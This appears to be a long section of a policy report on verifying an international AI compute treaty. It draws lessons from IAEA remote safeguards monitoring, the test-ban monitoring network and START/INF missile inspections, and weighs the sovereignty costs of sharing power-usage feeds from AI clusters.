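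Suppose inspectors measure the spent reactor fuel in 40 storage casks. Counting the casks a year later wouldn't prove that the same fuel is still inside, and opening every cask would be slow, expensive and hazardous. Inspectors therefore close the casks with numbered seals and leave a camera in the hall. If the seals are intact at the next inspection and the pictures have no gaps, the original measurement still holds. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nothing relevant changed between two inspections.

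A gap in monitoring breaks continuity even if nobody touched the casks, and inspectors may then have to measure everything again. Sometimes this is impossible, as it would be in Finland once spent fuel is welded into copper canisters and buried about 450 metres underground, as the country plans to do.

### Cameras, seals and detectors

The IAEA's cameras take still pictures instead of filming continuously, which saves battery power and makes the record easier to review. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) gives the interval between pictures as one second to ten minutes or more. Cameras in an enrichment plant take pictures often, but those in a storage hall can take fewer, because moving a cask requires a crane and takes long enough to appear in the pictures. Software finds the pictures that contain movement, and inspectors compare them with what the operator reported doing.

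The most common seal has long been a single-use metal cap, which inspectors replace and take back to headquarters to check. An electronic seal sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre and records the time and length of every opening. Operators can therefore open the seal without an inspector present, as long as the openings match their declared activities. By mid-2025 a new type of electronic seal was in use at eight facilities in four states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Five facilities had a laser curtain, which detects anyone entering a storage area and saves inspectors from sealing each cask.

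Radiation detectors track nuclear material as it moves. At reactors that refuel while running, the detectors count the fuel assemblies going from the core to the storage pond. A jump in radiation shows that something moved, and camera images usually show what it was.

Some instruments measure how a plant is operating. At research reactors, sensors record the temperature and flow of the cooling water, from which the IAEA calculates the reactor's power. A reactor running above its declared power may be making plutonium, so inspectors investigate. Monitoring a reactor's power is the closest nuclear equivalent to putting a power meter on an AI cluster. At enrichment plants, a newer monitor measures the gamma rays from uranium-235 in a pipe and calculates the total amount of uranium gas from the gas's pressure and temperature. Together, these give the enrichment level in real time. The IAEA first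 installed this monitor in January 2016, at Natanz in Iran.

### Encryption and the right to transmit

Depending on what the state has agreed to, the data sent from a site may include pictures, seal records, radiation readings and state-of-health data, which show only whether the instruments are working and undisturbed. The IAEA needs to know that nobody has altered the data on the way, and the state wants to keep outsiders from reading them. The current cameras protect their data with three layers of cryptography and store the secret keys in a core that reacts to tampering, inside a housing that shows signs of interference.

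Encryption can also prevent the host state from seeing what data is leaving its territory. *Implementation experiences on IAEA remote monitoring in India*, by Sankaran Nair, Temesgen and colleagues, describes how India solved this problem. Since 2017, one Indian facility has sent its seal data to the IAEA every day over a separate broadband line, using the IAEA's encryption hardware. Once a month the IAEA sends the data back to India's nuclear authority, which has its own decryption equipment.

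The IAEA returns the seal data to India only after it has received India's monthly declaration. Officials who saw the data first could adjust the declaration to match. Returning the data still lets India check what the IAEA received.

India's connection runs at about 2 megabits a second, compared with the 64 that the built-in counters of 100,000 AI chips would need.

The standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, lets the IAEA use seals and cameras but makes no provision for instruments that transmit on their own. The model additional protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, added one. A state that adopts the protocol must permit and protect communications between the IAEA's devices and its offices, including unattended transmission. The state and the IAEA can settle the details separately, and the arrangement must take account of commercially sensitive information.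 India accepted a similar provision in Article 6 of its own protocol.

By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had an additional protocol in force, but the IAEA still arranges remote data transmission site by site. In the year to June 2025, for example, it approved routine transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

### From Ahaus to 165 facilities

In the 1990s the IAEA wanted to reduce routine visits. Germany's support programme tested remote monitoring at a commercial spent fuel store at Ahaus, as part of wider work on digital cameras, electronic seals and radiation monitors. The main requirement was that all data reach headquarters complete and unaltered. Engineers also had to deal with unreliable equipment, large volumes of data and slow image transmission.

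By 2022 the IAEA was receiving more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states. In 2023 it monitored 165 facilities by remote transmission, roughly one in eight of the more than 1,300 facilities and other locations where its inspectors work. It maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras that year, including those that did not transmit. By June 2025 it had registered about 55,600 pieces of equipment, which cost more than €259 million and supported its work at its own offices and in 59 states.

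The IAEA puts the availability of its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended detectors above 99.9%, meaning less than one failure per thousand uses. That figure measures equipment failures, so it does not indicate how often a war or a government will cut the IAEA off from working equipment.

### Real-time data that stay on site

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan has the most intensive monitoring that Fournier describes. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and the plant is designed to extract about eight tonnes a year. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one weapon, so a 1% measurement error would make a full year's accounts uncertain by 80 kilograms, or about ten weapons' worth. Such accounts become less useful as plants get bigger, as do energy totals at AI sites.

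The IAEA therefore also monitors the process itself. More than 20 purpose-built systems, with hundreds of neutron and gamma detectors, send their readings in real time over a dedicated network to an IAEA inspection centre inside the plant. The IAEA and Japan run a laboratory at the plant to analyse samples.

Inspectors at Rokkasho can see readings immediately without having to send them off site. An AI inspectorate could copy this at the largest data centres, but it would have to station inspectors there. Rokkasho had not started commercial operation when Fournier wrote, so its monitoring had not yet been tested over years of full production.

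### A two-hour check at Chornobyl

At the former Chornobyl nuclear power plant in Ukraine, workers put old reactor fuel into canisters and weld them shut for long-term storage. The IAEA has to check the fuel before the welding, and a slow check would delay the work. *A Near Real Time System (NRTS) To Semi-automatically Verify The Activities* (Alessandrello, Bertl and Mingrone) describes software that does most of the checking automatically.

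Unattended detectors record the fuel as it moves through the building. Software compares their readings with what the operator declared. In under two hours, it notifies the IAEA and the operator that the data are complete and match the declaration, so the operator can weld the canister. In a test with real spent fuel, the software automatically verified the steps for filling and welding a canister with an efficiency of almost 97%.

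The IAEA and the European Commission are developing the same approach for Finland's burial site. *Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation* (Alessandrello, Ariciogullari and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the software would notify both international inspectorates, the Finnish authority and the operator, and inspectors would step in only at key decision points. By mid-2025 the IAEA had a first prototype and was developing another version for two facilities in Japan.

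Two hours is fast enough here because the work can wait for the result. The operator also has a reason to keep the detectors running, since a failed detector delays its own schedule. An AI treaty could similarly require that measurements match the operator's declaration before a large permitted run starts. This would not stop a secret run, because its operator would not ask for clearance.

### Sending only state-of-health data

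Argentina and Brazil accepted a much narrower feed. Their joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), shares cameras and detectors with the IAEA. In 2014 the two agencies proposed sending state-of-health data from these instruments to their headquarters. The system started in 2017 at two reactors, Atucha 2 in Argentina and Angra 2 in Brazil.

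The equipment could also send pictures and radiation readings, but the agreement allowed only state-of-health data, so inspectors still collect the rest on their visits. Moreira, Bonino and colleagues, in *Four Years of Experience on State of Health (SoH) Remote Data Transmission*, explain that each site sends its data twice a day through encrypted connections. The data include voltages, currents, battery levels and events such as a technician logging in or someone changing a memory card. Officials from both countries can use an auditing computer to check everything the sites transmit.

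On 2 December 2017 the software raised an alarm because a camera was drawing 202 milliamps, just above the limit of 200. In May 2019 it reported repeated faults in the system that counts spent fuel at one of the reactors. A technician visited on 13 May, and the system was working again by 24 May after the faulty module was replaced. Other alerts were less serious, such as a series of communication errors that was treated as critical until technicians found that no data had been lost.

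Without this feed, a broken camera might go unnoticed until the next visit, and the resulting gap could force inspectors to measure the fuel again. Moreira and colleagues credit the system with preventing a loss of continuity in some cases.

However, state-of-health data can't reveal a diversion of fuel if the instruments keep working normally. A similar feed from an AI cluster would warn the inspectorate within about 12 hours that a sensor had stopped, but the inspectorate would learn of a prohibited run only when it collected the sensor's recordings. The feed's main value would be making those recordings more likely to be complete.

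### Interruptions in Ukraine

In early March 2022, while Russian forces occupied Chornobyl, the IAEA lost its data link to the instruments there. It was receiving the data again by June.

The IAEA also lost its link to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces controlled and Ukrainian staff still operated. The link was down from 30 May 2022 until 12 June, when the IAEA and the plant's Ukrainian operator restored it. According to Modern Power Systems, the cameras kept taking pictures and storing them on site, so the IAEA could download them afterwards and check for gaps.

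Because the data was stored locally, it arrived up to 13 days late instead of being lost. A delay of that length may do little harm when monitoring nuclear fuel in storage, but a prohibited training run on 1,024 H100s could start and finish in that time.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, welcomed the repair but insisted that remote data could not replace inspectors, who had to verify the nuclear material in person at regular intervals. The IAEA has since said that remote data collection, unattended detectors, cameras and seals helped it maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine when inspectors had difficulty reaching sites.

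Remote monitoring equipment in a war zone is still vulnerable to attack. Monitoring of Ukraine's central spent fuel store, near Chornobyl, relies on unattended instruments that transmit data remotely. In June 2026 a drone badly damaged the store's fuel reception building, including the IAEA's office, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl*.

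### Iran

Iran's case is more worrying for a treaty because the government itself restricted the monitoring. Under a 2015 deal with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required, including cameras in workshops that made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to the workshops. The cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the recordings from inspectors and offered to hand them over if the sanctions ended.

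An attack in June 2021 damaged a workshop at Karaj, and Iran removed the cameras there. That September, Grossi told the IAEA's board that his confidence in continuity of knowledge had fallen significantly, according to Crisis Group. The Jerusalem Post reports that he said in November that the IAEA had been unable to restore its monitoring because Iran refused to admit inspectors to Karaj. In June 2022, after the board criticised Iran over undeclared nuclear material, Iran removed 27 more cameras, and it still had not handed over the recordings.

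A deal in 2023 allowed the IAEA to put some cameras back. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* quotes an IAEA spokesman who confirmed that work was under way at several sites. However, inspectors did not regain access to the centrifuge workshops, so the IAEA has no information on how many centrifuges Iran has now, and nobody can now observe the years of production it missed.

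The ordinary inspections broke down in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement reached in Cairo in September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran declared it terminated on 20 November. The United States and Israel began further attacks on 28 February 2026. In the months before the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) came out in June, inspectors were able to visit only one declared site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

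The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile is for 13 June 2025. It includes 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA has been unable to say how much Iran has now or where it is. It aims to detect the diversion of such material within one month, but by December 2026 it had gone almost 18 months without a check.

Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Because inspectors had never made a first count or installed a camera there, the IAEA had no continuity of knowledge to preserve.

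Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is to blame for the disruption to inspections. At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites*). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, Iranian state media, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Iran had told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks.

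Encryption and tamper-evident housings protect data from forgery, but they cannot stop a host state from withholding the recordings, removing the instruments or refusing entry to the people who maintain them. The IAEA at least knew when Iran did these things. An AI treaty could make the loss of a feed a violation in itself, but other states would still need to agree on how to respond.

### Fewer visits, but still thousands

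The IAEA estimated that remote transmission saved about 277 inspection days in 2010. For comparison, inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, although the two figures count days differently.

Statistical comparisons of the IAEA's yearly figures since 1980 have not found that more data streams led to fewer inspection days. Data streams may still have reduced inspections, since the IAEA's workload was growing at the same time and the comparisons may not fully separate the two effects. The comparisons do clearly link fewer inspection days to relaxing routine checks in states where the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. Each additional state under this policy was associated with about 176 fewer inspection days a year. To qualify, a state must first give inspectors wider access and more information, often for several years.

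With remote monitoring, inspectors no longer have to travel to collect data, and headquarters can detect a failing instrument early. Remote data also helped the IAEA maintain continuity of knowledge during the COVID-19 pandemic, when quarantine added 2,136 days to inspectors' time in the field in 2021 alone.

The IAEA still uses state declarations as the baseline, and checks them against instrument readings, samples, satellite images and other information. The Chornobyl software needs the operator's declaration of which fuel is being moved, and India's seal records have to match a monthly report. A detector reading at three in the afternoon becomes suspicious if the operator declared that nothing would move that day.

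### Where the comparison with chips fails

Nuclear inspectors can often make up for a gap in monitoring by measuring the material again. If Iran lets them return, they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms in the last estimate. They would then know whether any was missing, though they might not learn where it went. Computation leaves no comparable stock to measure, so after an 18-month gap at an AI cluster, counting the chips would not reveal what the cluster had computed. Inspectors would have to look for saved models and computer logs, which the operator could have deleted.

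Much nuclear monitoring also looks for activity where there should be none. In a storage hall, almost any movement deserves attention, so a picture every ten minutes is enough and false alarms are easy to check. A commercial data centre, by contrast, is busy all day, so activity alone does not indicate a violation.

Measurements are also easier to interpret at nuclear sites. A reactor's heat output is closely tied to the rate of fission, which limits how much plutonium it can make. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy an AI chip uses per operation varies widely, so a power reading leaves much more room for hidden work.

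The IAEA's methods would transfer best to chips that are switched off, which inspectors could seal and watch much as they do casks of spent fuel. Monitoring a running cluster would be more like monitoring the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, where the IAEA needed hundreds of detectors, a dedicated network and an on-site inspection centre.

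## Data sharing under the test-ban and missile treaties

The IAEA puts its instruments inside the plants it monitors. Negotiators of other treaties kept monitoring further from sensitive work by using remote sensors, exchanging recordings weeks after the event, or keeping inspectors at the factory gate.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories but cannot enter into force until nine more of 44 named states ratify it, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the treaty's International Monitoring System on a provisional basis. The finished system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of stations that had passed its technical checks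 by the end of 2025:

| Station type | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, as a supplement | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

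The first four types detect the energy from an explosion and locate its source. Radionuclide stations can show that the explosion was nuclear if some radioactive material escapes.

The primary seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations send raw data to Vienna in near real time, over satellite, mobile and internet links. Software there combines the signals into a list of events, which analysts review. Auxiliary stations record continuously but need to send data only on request. Radionuclide stations are slower because they draw air through a filter for a day, wait for natural radioactivity to fade and then measure what remains.

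This takes little bandwidth. In 2025 the links carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day worldwide, including data sent from Vienna back to governments. That is about 3.3 megabits a second, roughly a twentieth of what the built-in counters at one site with 100,000 AI chips would need.

The links worked 96.6% of the time in 2025, against the CTBTO's target of 99.5%, mostly because of long power cuts and maintenance at some stations. The average link was down for about 12 days. These outages do limited damage to test-ban monitoring, since a sizeable explosion reaches many stations and a state can't switch off the ones abroad. A data centre's feed has no such backup. Even at 99.5%, a link would be down for about 44 hours a year, enough for 15 prohibited runs on 100,000 H100s.

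The test-ban treaty (CTBTO, 2023) requires the data centre in Vienna to give every member state "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to everything it stores, raw or processed. The centre supplies the data and analysis, and governments judge for themselves whether anyone has broken the treaty.

Many governments have needed help to use their right to the test-ban treaty's monitoring data. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 states set up or revive a national data centre, and 19 have received equipment. If an AI inspectorate shared raw power readings on the same terms, the United States and China could analyse them immediately, while most other members would depend on the inspectorate's interpretation.

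### Why states accept these feeds

The network does not need sensors near weapons laboratories. A seismometer can show when and where an explosion happened and roughly how large it was, but very little about the bomb's design. Most of the data is of no military interest. According to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*, the system has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, along with earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and whale song.

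The host state also owns and operates the stations on its territory, although they come under the CTBTO's authority. Under the treaty, the organisation pays to run most of them. In return for data from its own stations, a state gets data from hundreds of others, some of which has civil uses. By the end of 2025, 22 states had signed agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings.

On-site inspections are a bigger concession, and the treaty sets more conditions on them. A state can request one using data from the network, its own intelligence or both. The 51-member council must vote within 96 hours, and at least 30 members must approve. The inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. The MIRI draft sets no deadline for its council's vote, so the test-ban treaty is a better model on this point. But no state can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

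Shared data have not ended disputes about compliance. In late 2025 President Trump accused China and Russia of secret nuclear tests, according to European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*. Both countries say they are observing the moratorium on testing. Without a right to inspect, other governments can only argue about the shared data and their own intelligence.

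AI training doesn't produce a signal that stations in other countries can pick up. The nearest equivalent to such a station would probably be a power meter on the grid just outside a data centre's fence. It would expose less than a probe on each chip, but it would still be on the host state's territory and measure one company's activity, and no stations abroad could confirm its readings.

### Missile telemetry, delivered in batches

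When a country test-fires a long-range missile, instruments on board measure its performance and broadcast the readings by radio. Other countries can intercept the broadcast, but they may not know what each reading represents, and encryption can make the data unreadable.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, required each country to share data from its missile tests. Its *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, published by the U.S. State Department, gave the country conducting a test 65 days to hand over tapes of everything the missile had broadcast, with a description of the data format. The country had to explain the physical meaning of only the readings needed to work out how the missile's stages accelerated, when they separated and when the missile released its warheads. It also had to supply a profile of the missile's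 acceleration, with at least five readings a second.

A country that received an incomplete or unreadable tape could complain, and the other side then had 45 days to explain the fault or send a new copy. Each side also had to demonstrate its playback equipment and let the other buy it.

The protocol allowed encryption on tests of retired missile types, and on up to two tests a year of one current type. Even then, it could cover only the front section of the missile, which carries the warheads, after that section had separated. Neither side could encrypt data about how the stages worked.

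The limits on encryption also discouraged forgery, because a government that doctored a tape risked exposure if the other side had recorded the same broadcast with its own antennas. Outsiders can't intercept readings from inside a data centre to check them this way, so an AI inspectorate would have to rely on signed data, seals and visits.

START shows that delayed telemetry can still be useful. A missile's readings were automatic and nearly continuous during the flight, but they arrived up to 65 days later. The delay mattered little because a country needs years to develop and deploy a new missile. If AI clusters sent their readings with a 65-day delay, the inspectorate would first see a 10^26 FLOP run on 10,000 H100s when it was a little over half finished. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s would have ended 53 days before its first readings arrived.

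New START, which replaced the first treaty in 2011, required much less data sharing. Its protocol limited the exchange to five launches a year for each side. According to the annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense, each country chose which launches to offer and could not encrypt the broadcasts from those launches. It could use any method to keep the readings from its other launches secret. Neither side had to share data from the warheads' re-entry vehicles.

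The two countries exchanged much less than the limit allowed. In February 2012 they agreed to share recordings of one launch each from the previous year, according to the U.S. State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission* (2012). They had 60 days to deliver the recordings, so the data could be up to 14 months old. They agreed on one launch each again for 2012, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reports. Flight data mattered less under New START because the treaty limited deployed warheads and launchers, which inspectors could count on the ground.

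In 2021 the two countries extended the treaty by five years. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sharing the required data, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. By late September, negotiations on a replacement had not begun, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

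### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had assembled one such missile, the SS-20, at a plant in Votkinsk, which continued to make a permitted missile, the SS-25. The two looked alike from outside, with similar first stages, canisters and railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main difference was inside, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

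The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and watch its exits around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, mainly for reciprocity, since that plant had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in 1987.

The inspection rules in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* left the inspected side with one main gate, served by one road and one railway line. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through it. The inspected side had to declare each large shipment before it reached the gate and state whether it contained a missile. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle, look inside large ones declared to carry no missile, and X-ray canisters declared to hold one. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened.

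Inspectors stationed at a missile plant under the INF Treaty could patrol its fence but could not go inside to see how the missiles were made. They also could not take a missile out of its canister. At the end of each month they wrote a report on the missiles that had left, and both sides kept a copy. For other missile sites, the treaty relied on a yearly quota of inspections, which fell from 20 to 10 over 13 years.

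The work was mostly routine. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles passed through each week, and the Soviet inspectors began with a tape measure and a measuring rod. The Americans had more difficulty with CargoScan, the X-ray machine they needed to measure the second stage. The Soviet side had to approve its design and operating rules, and the machine was not ready until early 1990, a year and a half after monitoring began.

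Soviet officials still disputed the scanner's radiation safety and the rules for storing its data. On 1 March 1990 they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile. The railcar stood under American guard until 9 March, when the Soviet side moved it out. Two more missile railcars left unscanned that day. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out a compromise. The scanner was in use by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

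During the dispute, inspectors measured the railcars by hand and had the first canister opened. Because they were on site, they could use a cruder check when the host blocked the better one. If the host blocked the feed to an AI inspectorate with only remote monitoring, it would have no other check until inspectors arrived.

Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START, which did not allow X-ray images but gave each missile a unique identifier for them to record.

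Monitoring the factory gate worked well for missiles because they are large and have to leave the factory before an army can use them. It would also suit AI chips, since inspectors could count the servers that enter and leave a registered site. But it would not reveal a training run, which takes place inside the building and produces a file that can leave through a cable. The two missiles also differed in their hardware, whereas an operator can disguise the power pattern of a training run by changing its software.

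### What treaty counts show

At a research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 for *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, international organisations did the inspecting 47.4% of the time. International inspectors used remote monitoring at 8 to 9 times the rate of states inspecting each other.

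The event lasted only two days, and the analysis gives the ratio for remote monitoring without the underlying numbers. Some of those numbers must be small, because if there are 99 mechanisms in total, the 4.9% of bilateral cases with international inspectors can be only two or three. If remote monitoring was similarly rare among states inspecting each other, one or two more cases would change the ratio greatly.

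The ratio also can't show that international inspectors are the reason for remote monitoring. The IAEA monitors material that can sit in storage for years, which suits cameras and seals, and the CTBTO listens for explosions anywhere on Earth. Two rivals counting each other's missiles had less use for either approach. Monitoring can also be continuous without being remote, as it was at Votkinsk, where people did it on site day and night.

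A count of treaty provisions doesn't measure how much states used them. New START's telemetry exchange would count the same whether the two sides shared data from five launches a year or one. The count also omits what states refused to accept in failed negotiations, because those produced no provisions.

Article IV of the test-ban treaty, which is multilateral, forbids interference with another state's satellites and other intelligence-gathering. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten such clauses in the database are in bilateral treaties, and that one would be new in a multilateral AI treaty. That finding seems to be wrong, or at least incomplete. They may have left out the test-ban treaty because it is not in force.

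The counts are most useful for showing what kinds of arrangement states have accepted before. A treaty with many members, like the web version of the MIRI draft, has many precedents for an international inspectorate that receives remote data. The version by Scher and colleagues, which the United States and China would jointly control, looks more like the bilateral treaties, in which remote monitoring was much rarer.

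Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as the main method for AI, but they list reasons to doubt the comparison with earlier arms treaties. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge how dangerous a model is as well as whether a training run took place. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, and inspection procedures would have to change with them.

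## Sovereignty objections to live feeds

Governments and companies have more reason to refuse a sensor on an AI cluster than a seismic station. The sensor would sit beside commercial research, customers' data and sometimes military work, while a seismic station reveals very little about the country that hosts it.

### Why reassuring access can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states keep arming, even when an agreement to stop would save both sides money, because proving compliance would let the other side see too much. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side look.

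In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Let τ be the chance that monitoring exposes a secret effort in a given period, and λ the chance that the effort succeeds in that period. The effort costs *k*, success brings a gain *G*, and being found out costs the cheater the benefits of the deal, worth up to *S*. Leaving out a small discount on future payoffs, the deal deters cheating if

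[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 20 and *k* is 1. Monitoring needs to catch the effort only 12.5% of the time if its chance of success per period is 20%, but 80% of the time if that chance is 50%. A large AI cluster is closer to the second case because it can finish a prohibited run within hours.

This sets a minimum level of monitoring, but there is also a maximum, because the same access may reveal weaknesses that the monitoring state could exploit in a war or an arms race. If that state learns enough, it may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. The maximum is lower when a state keeps other secrets in the places that inspectors need to see.

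Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval powers could still limit large warships because spies and newspapers could count them without inspections.

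In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower access, including a scanner at Votkinsk that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

The researchers chose the cases themselves, and much of the evidence is what officials said they feared. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because a state may be punished despite complying. False alarms could be far more common at a large AI site, which would make an AI treaty harder to sustain than the deals in the model.

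### What a year of power readings gives away

A hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts at full load. It draws a steady 90 megawatts during training and averages 60 megawatts while serving customers, with more by day than at night. In a 91-day quarter, the operator trains a model for 30 days and serves customers for the other 61.

The quarter's electricity use is 30 × 24 × 90 + 61 × 24 × 60 = 152,640 megawatt-hours, an average of about 70 megawatts. A quarter with no training and busier customers could produce the same total. Hourly readings for a year come to 8,760 numbers, which fit in a 35-kilobyte file, and they reveal much more:

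| What a rival wants to know | From hourly readings | From four quarterly totals |
|---|---|---|
| When the training run took place | Start and end to within about an hour, from 30 days of flat load | Nothing reliable |
| How large it could have been | Up to about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, from its length and the number of chips | A very loose upper limit |
| Whether the run failed and restarted | A nine-hour drop from 90 to 30 megawatts | Nothing, since the drop is 0.35% of the total |
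| Whether the operator added chips | A lasting 8-megawatt rise in peak load suggests about 8,000 more | Growth that busier customers could also explain |
| How much capacity is spare | The gap between usual and peak load, hour by hour | A rough average |
| How the site responds to a crisis | A sudden change of load on the day | Nothing |

These conclusions are uncertain because a large batch of inference could also produce a flat load, and an operator who expected rivals to read the file could run extra work to mislead them.

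Hourly readings would also be poor at catching violations, because averaging over an hour erases the regular pattern that training produces. They could therefore be too coarse for the inspectorate but still give a rival useful information.

Weekly totals would also reveal the month-long run. A week of training uses about 15,000 megawatt-hours and a week of serving customers about 10,000, so the run would appear as four weeks of high energy use. To hide it, the operator would have to report so rarely that the feed became a quarterly declaration.

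However, the MIRI draft would already require operators to report large permitted runs in advance, so the inspectorate would know the training schedule without a live feed. The feed would add information about undeclared work, but also about customer demand, breakdowns and spare capacity, which are mostly outside the inspectorate's remit.

### Better analysis and the demand for more access

In August 2026 Daley argued that AI will make this problem worse, because software that detects a prohibited run can also draw other conclusions from the same data. Even a series of bare confirmations that a laboratory is complying may reveal the timing of its experiments. A rival could combine these confirmations with satellite images, job advertisements, research papers and records of equipment purchases.

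Suppose the load at the hypothetical site falls at the end of a training run and the company releases a model ten weeks later. After seeing this twice, a rival could use the next fall to predict a release. The rival can also keep the data, so a government has to consider what future software might extract from them as well as what analysts can learn today.

Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences shares less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, and the demand increases the first state's fear of spying. Better analysis may recover some of the lost ability to detect violations, but it also makes the shared data more revealing, which can make agreement harder.

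This argument draws on arms-control history, and nobody has measured the effect for AI. Better analysis could also help states that share no data. Coe and Vaynman argue that the first strategic arms talks between the superpowers succeeded, after an earlier attempt had failed, because satellites let each side count the other's missiles without permission. If AI helps governments learn more from their own satellites and intelligence, they may need less from a live feed. Daley's loop is strongest if analysts need the feed itself, which is more likely for monitoring the work inside a data centre than for checking its size or location.

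Daley answers these objections with a design requirement called "filterability". The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it an open question whether anyone can do this for AI computing against a hostile state.

### Military and intelligence computing

A defence ministry has the strongest case against a live feed. A cluster that analyses intercepted messages would be busier before a military operation, so an enemy with access to the feed could use its power data to anticipate the operation. The enemy could also learn which sites matter most and how long they take to recover from a fault, which would help it choose targets. No ministry would want to depend on an inspectorate's promise to keep the data secret.

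One way to answer sovereignty objections is to set different rules for sensitive sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but left out military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend such gaps because the inspected state may not be able to safely accept a deal with perfect transparency.

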